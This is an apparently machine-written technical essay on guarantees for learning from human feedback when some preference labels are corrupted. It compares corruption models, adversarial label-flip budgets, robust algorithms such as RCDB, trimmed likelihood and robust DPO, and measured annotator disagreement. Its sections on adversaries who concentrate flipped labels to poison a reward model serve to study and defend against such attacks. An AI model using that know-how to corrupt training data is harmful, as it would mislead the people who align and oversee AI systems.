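# Guarantees for learning from human feedback when the number of corrupted labels is unknown

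## Preference labels and the corruption budget

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. People who label hundreds of pairs get tired, misread answers and disagree with one another, and a few of them lie, so some labels favor the worse answer.

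Theorists have responded with guarantees that the trained system will come within a stated distance of the best one, as long as no more than a stated number of labels are corrupted. Someone has to supply that number. For example, *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning diffusion policies (models used mostly to control robots), has a setting for the estimated upper bound on the share of corrupted labels, which the user must supply. The right estimate depends on what "corrupted" means, which depends on how the labels are used to train the system.

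### From labels to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic three-step recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people a prompt with two answers, collect their preference labels, and use the labels to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single number as its score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The policy is this adjusted model, viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

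The Bradley-Terry model connects labels to rewards. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance that the higher-reward response is preferred rises to 73% with a reward gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. Fitting the reward model means choosing rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Surprising labels influence this fit more than expected ones. When the model already assigns a gap of 3, a label that contradicts the gap produces a gradient on the rewards about twenty times as large as a label that agrees with it.

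Training the policy then amplifies errors in the rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this last step as balancing expected reward against distance from a reference policy, normally the model before this step. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) gives the best policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight on staying close to the reference. With β = 0.1, bad labels that inflate an answer's reward by 0.5 multiply its odds against a rival by e⁵, or about 148. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, puts this formula into the Bradley-Terry model and fits the policy directly to the labels. It needs no separate reward model but depends on the labels just as much.

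### Clean labels that favour the worse answer

The Bradley-Terry model treats labelling as random. When one answer is better by a reward gap of 0.5, about 62% of clean labels favour it and about 38% favour the worse one. The theorems count both groups as clean, and the fitting procedure uses the split between them to estimate the gap. Changing every label to favour the better answer, even as a well-meant correction, would therefore corrupt about 38% of the labels, and the data would imply an unlimited gap.

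Suppose 200 annotators each label 500 comparisons, giving a dataset of 100,000. That is an ordinary size. Lambert puts the customary figure for early recipes at about 100,000 prompts (OpenAI's InstructGPT used 33,000) and counts about a million preference pairs in Tülu 3, a later open recipe. If every pair in the dataset has a reward gap of 0.5, about 37,800 labels favour the worse answer even if no annotator makes a mistake. A guarantee that assumes at most 5% corrupted labels allows for 5,000 here. An expert who counted the labels favouring the worse answer would find more than seven times that many, but the guarantee's assumption could still hold.

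### Three meanings of "corrupted"

The expert and the theorem are counting different things. People who work with preference data use "corrupted", "noisy" and "wrong" for at least three:

- a label that differs from the one the assumed labelling process would have produced, which is what the theorems mean;
- a label that differs from what the same person would say with more time and care;
- a label that favours the answer that is in fact worse.

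One label can fit all three descriptions, as when a tired annotator misclicks on an easy pair, but a label can easily fit only some of them. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) imagine an untrained annotator who prefers a household robot that finishes its task efficiently, at some risk to the furniture. The annotator may well give the same answer after careful thought, yet the label rewards the worse behaviour. Whether this label counts as corrupted for a theorem depends on whose reward function the theorem takes as the true one.

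The meaning of "corrupted" can change even within one paper. In their theory, Bukharin and colleagues treat a label drawn from the Bradley-Terry model as clean and model corruption as an added shift in the odds for a small number of comparisons. In their robot simulations, they list three kinds of noise, and the mildest setting of one of them draws labels from exactly the Bradley-Terry model. They call this noise because in the simulations they count labels that contradict the true reward. That count is sensible in a simulation, where the true reward is known, but it differs from the quantity in the theorem.

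The gap matters most when annotators share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferences for fluent wrong answers and for longer answers among the common sources of error in preference data. Suppose all 200 annotators skim, and skimming leads them to favour confident prose. Their labels may fit a Bradley-Terry model very well, with a reward function that gives higher scores to answers that sound sure. That function is the true reward in the mathematical sense, since it generates the labels. No label is corrupted, so the guarantee holds in full, but the resulting policy is close to the best one at sounding sure. The theorem does not require the true reward to match the facts or what the annotators would think on reflection.

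The theorem allows the true reward to be real quality, but the assumption then becomes much harder to meet. Suppose a fifth of the data, 20,000 comparisons, pairs a correct answer that is better by 0.5 with a wrong one that is more fluent, and only 30% of annotators pick the correct one. Clean labelling would have given it 62%, so at least 32% of these labels, about 6,450, must count as corrupted. This one shared bias exceeds the whole allowance of 5,000. Rates can be far higher when labels are measured against a reward fixed in advance. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the task's own reward in 60% and 55% of cases in two robot-control datasets.

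For some comparisons, the real quality of the answers may not determine which label is correct. The textbook's example is a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. A label also ranks only the two answers shown, so, as Lambert points out, a correct label can rank a wrong answer above a worse one.

### Counting corruption: budgets, rates and adversaries

The corruption a guarantee allows can be expressed as a number of labels or as a share of them. The corruption budget, C, is the largest number of corrupted labels under which the guarantee still holds. The corruption rate, ε, is the corrupted share of all labels. In the running example, a 5% limit on ε means C = 5,000, equivalent to every label from ten annotators or 25 labels from each of the 200.

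A corruption assumption must specify how the corruption is chosen as well as how much there is. The mildest common version is random flipping, in which every label has the same small chance of being reversed. Huber contamination is harsher. *Square$\chi$PO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for preference labels in which each label independently comes from the clean process with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary bad source with probability ε, so chance determines which labels the bad source supplies.

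*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives the standard definition of strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects the clean data and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it with arbitrary data. In one version for preference data, the adversary can change only the labels.

The difference is large. Suppose that 40,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are medical questions, each with a reward gap of 0.5, and that ε is 5% throughout. On average, the labels on those questions would be as follows.

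| Corruption at 5% | Labels for the better answer, out of 40,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 24,900 |
| Random flipping | 24,400 |
| Huber contamination, bad source always favours the worse answer | 23,650 |
| Strong contamination, all 5,000 changes made here | 19,900 |

Under Huber contamination, the bad source corrupts about 5% of any large group of labels, which here means about 2,000 of the medical labels. The strong adversary instead uses its whole budget on the medical labels and reverses their majority. A guarantee proved for random flipping gives no protection against this, even though both assumptions are stated as "at most 5% corrupted".

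Huber's model also sets no hard cap on the number of corrupted points. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that only the expected number is fixed, at ε times the size of the dataset. In the running example, the number of labels from the bad source would usually land between about 4,865 and 5,135, so roughly half of such datasets would contain more than 5,000. A slightly larger budget would cover that overshoot. Independence is the more serious restriction. Ten annotators who label everything maliciously fit strong contamination but not Huber's model, because their bad labels arrive in blocks of 500.

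Authors do not always use the names of contamination models in the standard way, so it helps to check the formal definition. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) say they assume Huber contamination, but their formal assumption lets an attacker inspect the dataset and modify up to a fraction ε of it, including answers as well as labels. This is strong contamination, so their guarantee is broader than the name suggests.

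Everything above concerns a fixed dataset. In online learning, the system repeatedly chooses two answers, receives a label, and updates. Work in this setting usually distinguishes a strong adversary, which decides what to corrupt after seeing the learner's choice, from a weak one, which must decide before. Di, He and Gu (2024) study a strong adversary in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. In each round, the adversary sees the chosen pair and the clean label, which comes from a model of the Bradley-Terry type, and then decides whether to flip the label. The total number of flips over all rounds is at most C.

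The budgets of weak and strong adversaries also count corruption differently, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, which studies numerical rewards instead of comparisons. A weak adversary has to prepare a corruption for every action the learner might take, and its budget counts the largest one in each round, whether or not the learner takes that action. A strong adversary's budget counts only the corruption that the learner receives. The strong count is therefore never larger than the weak one, so a guarantee against a strong adversary with budget C also covers a weak adversary with the same budget, but the reverse does not follow.

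For human labelling, the strong adversary is usually the right model. An annotator reads both answers before choosing, so a mistake, a prejudice or a lie can depend on what they say, as when a fluent but false answer misleads the annotator. A weak adversary could model only faults that were in place before the annotator read the answers, such as a habit of always clicking the left-hand answer or a software bug that swaps the buttons for a day.

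Strong contamination treats annotator errors as the work of an adversary who has seen the entire dataset. The assumption is useful even if annotators are tired rather than malicious, because it allows errors to cluster without specifying where. Human errors tend to cluster on pairs that are hard to judge and pairs in which the worse answer is appealing. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder model that keeps the inputs clean and lets the source of bad responses depend on the input, much as an annotator's error may depend on the two answers being compared. However, this model gives every input the same probability ε of a bad response, and the paper's results are for numerical responses in linear regression.

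Suppose the guarantee for the 100,000 comparisons assumes strong contamination of at most 5%. Its usefulness depends on whether it is realistic that no more than 5,000 of these labels differ from what the assumed process would have produced. It also depends on whether the promised result gets slightly worse or no longer holds at all if the true number is 6,000 or 20,000, and on whether anyone can measure the rate. Measuring it is hard because each comparison has only one label, and the label that the clean process would have produced is not recorded.

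## Reading a guarantee that assumes a known budget

When a guarantee assumes a known budget, C or ε, the algorithm usually takes that budget as a setting and the error bound includes a term that grows with it. A reader who finds both can roughly estimate the bound for a given dataset. The calculations below ignore constants and logarithmic factors unless a theorem states them, so they compare the sizes of terms but do not predict an exact loss.

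### Online learning with at most C flips

Di and colleagues assume that d numbers, called features, describe each answer to a prompt, and that the answer's reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner knows the features but not the coefficients in the sum. In each round, their algorithm (robust contextual dueling bandits, or RCDB) goes through four steps:

1. It estimates the coefficients from all past labels, with a separate weight on each label.
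2. It picks the two answers with the highest total estimated reward, plus a bonus for pairs whose comparison is still uncertain.
3. It receives a label, which the adversary may have flipped.
4. It gives that label a weight of min{1, α/u}, where u is the uncertainty about the pair's reward difference before the label arrived.

The uncertainty u is large when the two answers differ in a way that earlier comparisons barely covered. A label on such a pair can shift the estimate a long way, so a flip does the most harm there. The weight limits the shift from any single label to α, so C flipped labels can shift the estimate by at most αC. Ordinary labelling noise shifts it by about √(d/κ), where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that maps reward differences to choice probabilities. Di and colleagues set α = √d/(C√κ), which makes αC equal to √(d/κ), so the flips shift the estimate no more than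 the noise does.

The price is slower learning. A larger C means a smaller α, and more labels then get a reduced weight. Over T rounds, the rounds with full weight contribute regret of order d√T/κ and the rounds with reduced weight contribute dC/κ. The theorem adds them:

regret ≤ order of (d√T + dC)/κ, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here δ is a failure probability that the user chooses, and regret counts the shortfall of both answers shown in each round.

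Suppose the 100,000 comparisons in the running example arrive one per round and C is 5,000. The square root of T is about 316, so the corruption term is about 16 times the statistical term. The two terms would be equal if about 316 labels, or 0.3%, were flipped.

This is still a good bound by the standards of the field. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), which covers numerical rewards, recounts that the first results of this kind, from 2018, multiplied C by a function of T. A term of C√T would be about 1.6 million here, while the total loss over 100,000 rounds is at most 100,000 if each round loses at most 1. Bounds that add C instead have since become the usual benchmark. Work on harder versions of the problem often keeps the same budget. For example, *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown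 Delays* (2026) lets labels arrive late but still caps the total number of flips at C.

Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of their bound for every preference curve. Their proof for the corruption term uses d possible answers, one with a reward of 1/4 and the rest with 0. Whenever the good answer appears in a comparison, the adversary replaces the label with a coin flip, stopping after C such comparisons. Until then, every comparison looks like a tie. Each round shows two answers, so after dC/4 rounds at least half of the answers have appeared fewer than C times. If the good answer is among them, the labels so far don't distinguish it from the others, and the learner has lost reward in nearly every round, for a total loss of order dC.

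The proof uses a straight-line preference curve. With the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, the constant κ can greatly affect the bound. The slope of that curve is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 and only about 0.045 at a gap of 3, so allowing gaps of up to 3 multiplies the whole bound by 22. Di and colleagues have a second algorithm for the logistic curve that removes 1/κ from the main statistical term. They could not remove it from the corruption term because a strong adversary can concentrate its flips on comparisons where the slope is smallest. With gaps of up to 3, the corruption term in that bound is nearly 300 times the main statistical term, so the refinement helps with clean data but not with a dataset that has 5,000 flips.

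### A fixed count and a fixed fraction

Papers often describe a bound like d√T + dC as "sublinear" in T, meaning that the average loss per round goes to zero as data accumulate. That is true if C stays at 5,000. If a constant 5% of the labels are corrupted, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the average loss levels off above zero.

| Rounds | Statistical term per round | Corruption term per round, C fixed at 5,000 | Corruption term per round, ε fixed at 5% |
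|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003d | 0.05d | 0.05d |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001d | 0.005d | 0.05d |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0003d | 0.0005d | 0.05d |

A fixed count might suit a single attack, such as one batch of purchased votes, but it describes tired or careless annotators poorly because they keep making mistakes for as long as they work. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that the share of wrong labels in preference data does not shrink as the dataset grows. The last column is therefore usually the relevant one for human feedback, and the guarantee is an average loss of order dε, however much data you collect.

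How bad that is depends on d. If a round can lose at most 1, then at ε = 5% the bound is empty once d reaches 20, because it then allows the largest possible loss. When this theory is applied to a language model, the features are usually the outputs of the network just before its last layer, and there are often thousands of them. With 4,000 features and 100,000 labels, C would have to be below 25 for the bound not to be empty. An empty bound gives no reason to think the trained model is good, though the model may still be good.

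### Offline learning by trimming

Most preference data are collected before training, and methods for such data use the budget differently. Mandal and colleagues fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which jointly chooses a reward function and a share 1 − ε of the data to make the labels in that share as probable as possible. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between fitting a reward function and keeping the 95,000 labels that this function makes most probable. It stops when another round would improve the fit by less than ε². Because the adversary they assume can change answers as well as labels, the algorithm first rescales and filters the features.

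Trimming removes the labels that fit the model worst, whether or not they are corrupted. Suppose again that every pair has a reward gap of 0.5, and that the reward model has only this one number to learn. Clean data contain about 62,200 labels for the better answer and 37,800 for the worse one. The 5,000 labels that fit worst all come from the second group, so trimming drops 5,000 clean labels and estimates a gap of 0.64. If an adversary has flipped 5,000 labels to favour the worse answers, trimming improves the estimate from 0.29 to 0.42. If the adversary has instead flipped 5,000 labels to favour the better answers, trimming worsens the estimate from 0.72 to 0.88. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the error is small when ε is small. Trimming is more useful when the gaps are large, because a flipped label then stands out from the clean ones.

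After fitting the reward, the algorithm computes a policy with a method that is also robust to corruption. The policy's suboptimality gap depends on coverage. Mandal and colleagues give three bounds on this gap, all for linear rewards with known features. The best rate requires uniform coverage, meaning that the comparisons vary substantially in every direction of the feature space. The other two require coverage mainly of what the target policy does. The table shows how each bound depends on ε and omits factors that grow with the number of features.

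| What the data must cover | Dependence on ε | At ε = 5% | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction | ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Directions the target policy uses, and its average features | √ε | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Directions the target policy uses | ε^(1/4) | 0.47 | 0.32 |

For the first row, Mandal and colleagues prove a dependence of ε·exp(√ln(1/ε)), which is 0.28 at ε = 5%. The exponent 1 − o(1) approaches 1 only as ε goes to zero, so reading the bound as 0.05 at that level would understate it. This "near-linear" rate is smaller than √ε only when ε is below about 1.8%.

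The fourth root comes from a limitation of the algorithm. Its policy-learning routine returns how much reward is achievable under a candidate reward function, but not how that amount would change if the reward function changed slightly, so the algorithm has to estimate the change from differences between inexact values. A routine that returns the change directly gives √ε. The difference matters when deciding whether to pay for cleaner labels, because halving a bound of order √ε requires a fourfold cut in the corruption rate, from 5,000 bad labels to 1,250, while halving one of order ε^(1/4) requires a sixteenfold cut, to about 310.

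The conditions for these rates are demanding at 5% corruption. The uniform-coverage theorem requires a minimum amount of variation in each direction. For single answers whose feature vectors have length at most 1, the total variation is limited, so the theorem cannot apply with more than 16 features. The fourth-root theorem needs at least d⁵/ε³ labels for d features, so 100,000 labels are enough for one feature but not for two. The √ε theorem needs d⁴/ε² labels even with favourable coverage, so 100,000 labels are enough for at most three features.

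When coverage is not uniform, the algorithm uses ε a second time. It keeps every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, then looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. For single answers, a reward function is kept if its average log-likelihood is within 6ε√d of the best, plus a small sampling term, where d is the number of features. When ε is 5%, this margin is 0.3√d. A reward function that gives all answers the same score predicts each label with probability one half, so its average log-likelihood is never more than 0.69 below the best. With six or more features, the margin exceeds 0.69, so the method always keeps this function and cannot rule out that all answers are equally good.

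The same pattern holds with several decision-makers. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study n agents, each with its own preference labels, under strong contamination. They measure how much the agents could gain in total if each changed its own policy while the others kept theirs. Their bound on this gain is near-linear in ε under uniform coverage, and of order √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium (a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone) and each agent's deviations from it. Both bounds also grow in proportion to n, as expected for a sum over agents. Nika and colleagues point out that the known lower bounds, which are linear in ε, assume uniform coverage. It is an open question whether √ε is unavoidable under weaker coverage or better methods could improve on it.

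### Why some loss is unavoidable

A better algorithm might improve the exponents, but it cannot remove the loss. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves this for learning from numerical rewards. With d features, H decision steps and a corrupted fraction ε, no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap smaller than order dHε on every problem, even if the adversary changes only the rewards.

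The argument is by counting. Suppose there are ten kinds of answer, one decision step, and 100,000 ratings between 0 and 1. At least one kind has no more than 10,000 ratings. An adversary who can corrupt 5% of all ratings can use all 5,000 corruptions to fake half of that kind's ratings, raising its average by as much as 0.5. If another kind is truly better by 0.25, the data can now make it look worse by 0.25. The learner cannot distinguish this from a world in which the ratings are honest and the first kind really is better. Whichever kind it chooses, it loses 0.25 in one of the two worlds, which is dε/2 for d = 10 kinds and a corrupted fraction ε = 0.05.

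By concentrating its corrupted labels on the kind of answer with the fewest ratings, an adversary can turn an overall corruption rate of ε into a rate of dε there. More data do not help, because the adversary's budget grows with the dataset, and neither does a better design, because some kind of answer always has the fewest ratings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε, which is 20 in the running example. They contrast this with estimating a single average from corrupted data, where good methods have an error that does not grow with the dimension. Here the adversary needs to spoil only one of the many separate quantities that the learner has to estimate from the same pool of data.

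Their theorem concerns ratings. Di and colleagues use a similar argument to prove a lower bound with the same factor of d for comparisons, though in online learning. Both results describe the worst case. Real annotators do not deliberately concentrate their errors on the least sampled kind of answer, but their errors may still fall there because rare topics are often the hard ones.

### Random flips at a known rate

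Some guarantees do promise that the error vanishes with more data, despite a constant corruption rate. They can do so because they assume a much milder kind of corruption. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is flipped at random with the same probability ε, below one half, and that the learner knows ε. They change the DPO loss to

[(1 − ε) × (loss for the label as recorded) − ε × (loss for the reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

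Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. Let L be the loss on the clean label and L′ the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − ε the label is intact and the numerator is (1 − ε)L − εL′. With probability ε it is flipped and the numerator is (1 − ε)L′ − εL. Averaging the two cases cancels the L′ terms and leaves (1 − 2ε)L, which becomes L after dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2ε.

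The flips then only reduce precision. The error in the policy's parameters is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for n labels, so the method needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data. This factor is 1.23 at a flip rate of 5% and 25 at 40%. At 5%, 100,000 noisy labels give about the same precision as 81,000 clean ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on generating positive film reviews. They trained on 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which they had flipped at random. After 1,000 training steps, a separate sentiment model gave the reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as for DPO on clean data. Ordinary DPO on the flipped data scored 0.88. The researchers introduced exactly the noise that the loss corrects, so the experiment is a good check of the theorem under its own assumptions but provides little evidence about other kinds of noise.

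In the running example, a correction for 5% random flips can fail even when exactly 5% of the labels are flipped. If the flips are random, they slightly lower the share of medical labels that favor the better answer, and the corrected loss compensates for this. If an adversary concentrates all 5,000 flips on the medical questions, most of those labels favor the worse answer. The same correction doesn't restore the original majority, so the policy learns to prefer the worse answers.

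Without good coverage, the suboptimality bound in *Provably Robust DPO* shrinks only like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels. Later work by Zhou and colleagues obtains n^(−1/2) for the same kind of corruption, which for 100,000 labels reduces this factor from 0.056 to 0.003. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) relaxes the noise model by allowing the flip rate to depend on whether the first or second answer shown was preferred, and proves that this case reduces to a single symmetric rate.

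A more ambitious extension lets the flip probability vary between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces FA-DPO, which estimates this probability along with the policy, and proves that the corrected loss on flipped data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* points out that this result holds only if the model of the flip probability is correct. Instead of a single flip probability, the user has to supply the right form for a function that predicts it, which may be harder to check.

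*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) again considers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, up to a budget of K. Its Trim-K method removes the K pairs whose answers differ most in their features, because flipping those pairs would change the training gradient most. Unlike trimmed likelihood, Trim-K ignores the labels, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot influence which pairs it removes. The gradient bound has one term for the information lost by removing pairs and another for the flipped labels that remain. Both are of order K/N, where N is the number of pairs. With K = 5,000 and N = 100,000, K/N is 0.05, and neither term shrinks with more data if K grows in proportion to N. Converting the gradient bound into a bound on the policy's parameters reintroduces a factor of at least d, because the proof divides by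 the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction.

### What the guarantee covers

All of these theorems define success relative to clean labels. Di, Mandal, Chowdhury and their colleagues measure against the reward function that generates those labels, including any bias that all annotators share. Yang and colleagues guarantee only a policy close to the one that DPO would have produced from the clean dataset, which may itself be poor.

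The promise also belongs to a particular algorithm. A team that trains with ordinary DPO on data with fewer than 5,000 corrupted labels cannot cite a theorem about trimmed likelihood or RCDB. It would have to run that method, with the budget as its setting. Several further assumptions are easy to miss because they stand in a different part of the paper from the bound:

- **Linear rewards with known features.** Training a language model normally changes its features. Nika and colleagues keep to linear rewards partly because they know of no corruption-robust likelihood method for more general ones. Chowdhury and colleagues extend their parameter bound to neural policies, but part of the error then remains however large the dataset.
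- **A known preference curve.** The theorems take the link between reward gaps and choice probabilities as given and put a limit on the size of the gaps. If the true curve has another shape, even uncorrupted labels break the assumption.
- **Coverage.** The offline bounds on policy quality need data that represent at least the target policy. A budget says nothing about prompts that nobody sampled.
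- **What the adversary may change.** A guarantee against flipped labels does not cover altered prompts or answers.

Experiments have not yet shown how well these methods work in real training, where the assumptions may not hold. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world with linear rewards, and leave tests on fine-tuning large language models to future work. Every bound here also assumes that the supplied budget is large enough. If the real number of flips exceeds the C given to RCDB, the theorem gives no bound better than the largest possible loss.

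## Comparing the assumed budget with measured error

In the running example, the guarantee allows 5,000 corrupted labels out of 100,000, or 5%. Researchers have checked real preference data by having people label the same pair again, comparing ordinary annotators with experts, and re-labelling datasets after their release. Most of the disagreement rates they report are well above 5%. These rates don't measure corruption, because nobody observes the label that the clean process would have produced.

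### Agreement between annotators

People who label the same pair twice often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, 10 participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 79%, even if the comparisons were independent.

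In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score a model's answers from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers searched for very similar items that one person had scored more than once and counted a difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs of scores in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the model answered "Hello" with an offer of help.

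The PluriHarms figure is probably too high, because four of its seven prompt pairs differed enough in meaning that one prompt warranted a higher score. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the scores changed by more than 15 points.

When an annotator changes a label, neither label is necessarily corrupted, since clean labels also vary when two answers are nearly equal. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. This pattern is harder to dismiss as random, and errors that lean one way do not cancel out as more people label. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

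Experts also disagree with one another. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. Two coin flips would agree half the time, so papers often report kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Here kappa was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

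Agreement is lower still in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, with a tie as one possible verdict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies about 39% of the pairs as diverging preferences and reports a weighted kappa of 0.27, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

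Some datasets report much higher agreement, partly because their makers filtered out disagreement. The first annotations for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset (2024) had a kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness. This rose to 0.71 after human reviewers checked the annotations and the team kept only the three that agreed best out of up to five per sample. These steps removed about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to the successor dataset and also dropped samples on which even the three closest annotators disagreed widely. The remaining 40,476 comparisons have a kappa of 0.89.

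Such filtering may well remove careless work, but it also removes a careful annotator whom three hasty ones outvote. Kappa rises in both cases, so a kappa of 0.89 after filtering cannot support a claim that few labels are wrong.

The older figures are in the same range as the new ones. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. OpenAI had screened them, partly for agreement with its own researchers.

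### Agreement with experts and researchers

Comparing two groups of annotators can reveal errors that are common in one group and rare in the other. Jha compared the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, its authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

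Jha treats the 9.2% as a lower bound, reasoning that unanimous pairs are easier. But across all 10,461 comparisons, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how pairs that split a group are handled.

People often collect such labels to rank models, and these differences barely affect the rankings. When Jha ranked the six models in each dataset by expert labels and then by the other group's labels, the rankings were identical. Errors on single pairs can cancel out in a model's average score. But a reward model learns from the individual labels, so matching rankings are poor evidence that the labels are fit for training.

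In one comparison, annotators gave opposite verdicts less than 5% of the time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with annotators hired from the general public on the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. With so few cases, the true rate of opposite verdicts could be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

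The rate is also low because annotators could call two responses equally good. On the remaining 25.5% of pairs, one group called the responses equal and the other picked a winner. In many preference datasets, annotators must pick a winner. If these annotators had flipped a coin whenever they saw a tie, about half of those pairs would have received opposite labels, raising the total rate of opposite labels to about 17%. Pairs that both groups called equal would raise it further.

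According to the 2023 survey, labellers in early work on summarisation agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points). The researchers had reached that level by staying in close contact with the labellers.

Expert judgement is an imperfect reference, since MultiPref's experts disagreed with one another, but it matters most where facts decide which answer is better. Fortune (2023) reported that Google contract workers without specific expertise assessed chatbot answers on subjects such as medication doses, with deadlines as short as three minutes. The report gives no error rate for that work, but 40,000 of the comparisons in the running example are medical questions, and the error rate on those could be much higher than the average over all topics.

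### Re-labelling published datasets

In the most recent large audit, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for patterns in the labels of seven datasets instead of checking them one at a time. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few features that people can describe in words. They then estimated how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

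On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. The researchers confirmed that many of these votes favoured unsafe answers over correct refusals. They flipped the 1,000 labels that showed the pattern most strongly and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety part of a standard test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing gives 25%. Its other scores stayed within the margin of error.

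A thousand labels would be only a fifth of the budget in the running example, but they had a large effect because they all pushed in the same direction. Whether they count as corrupted depends on whether the true reward reflects the preferences of the voters or those of a developer who wants dangerous requests refused. Annotators of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, showed the opposite preference to the voters, and complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points in their labels.

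Automatic cleaning offers another possible estimate of label error. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets by comparing models trained on the cleaned data with models trained on the original. For two methods that require the user to set how much data to remove, they conclude that removing 20% to 30% works best, and they note that this matches earlier estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF.

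That does not establish an error rate of 20% to 30%. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from the language model GPT-4, removing the 20% of pairs whose labels got the least support from a set of reward models gave mixed results. The new model won or tied 68% of its comparisons with the old one, but its average score from a separate reward model fell from 4.11 to 3.89.

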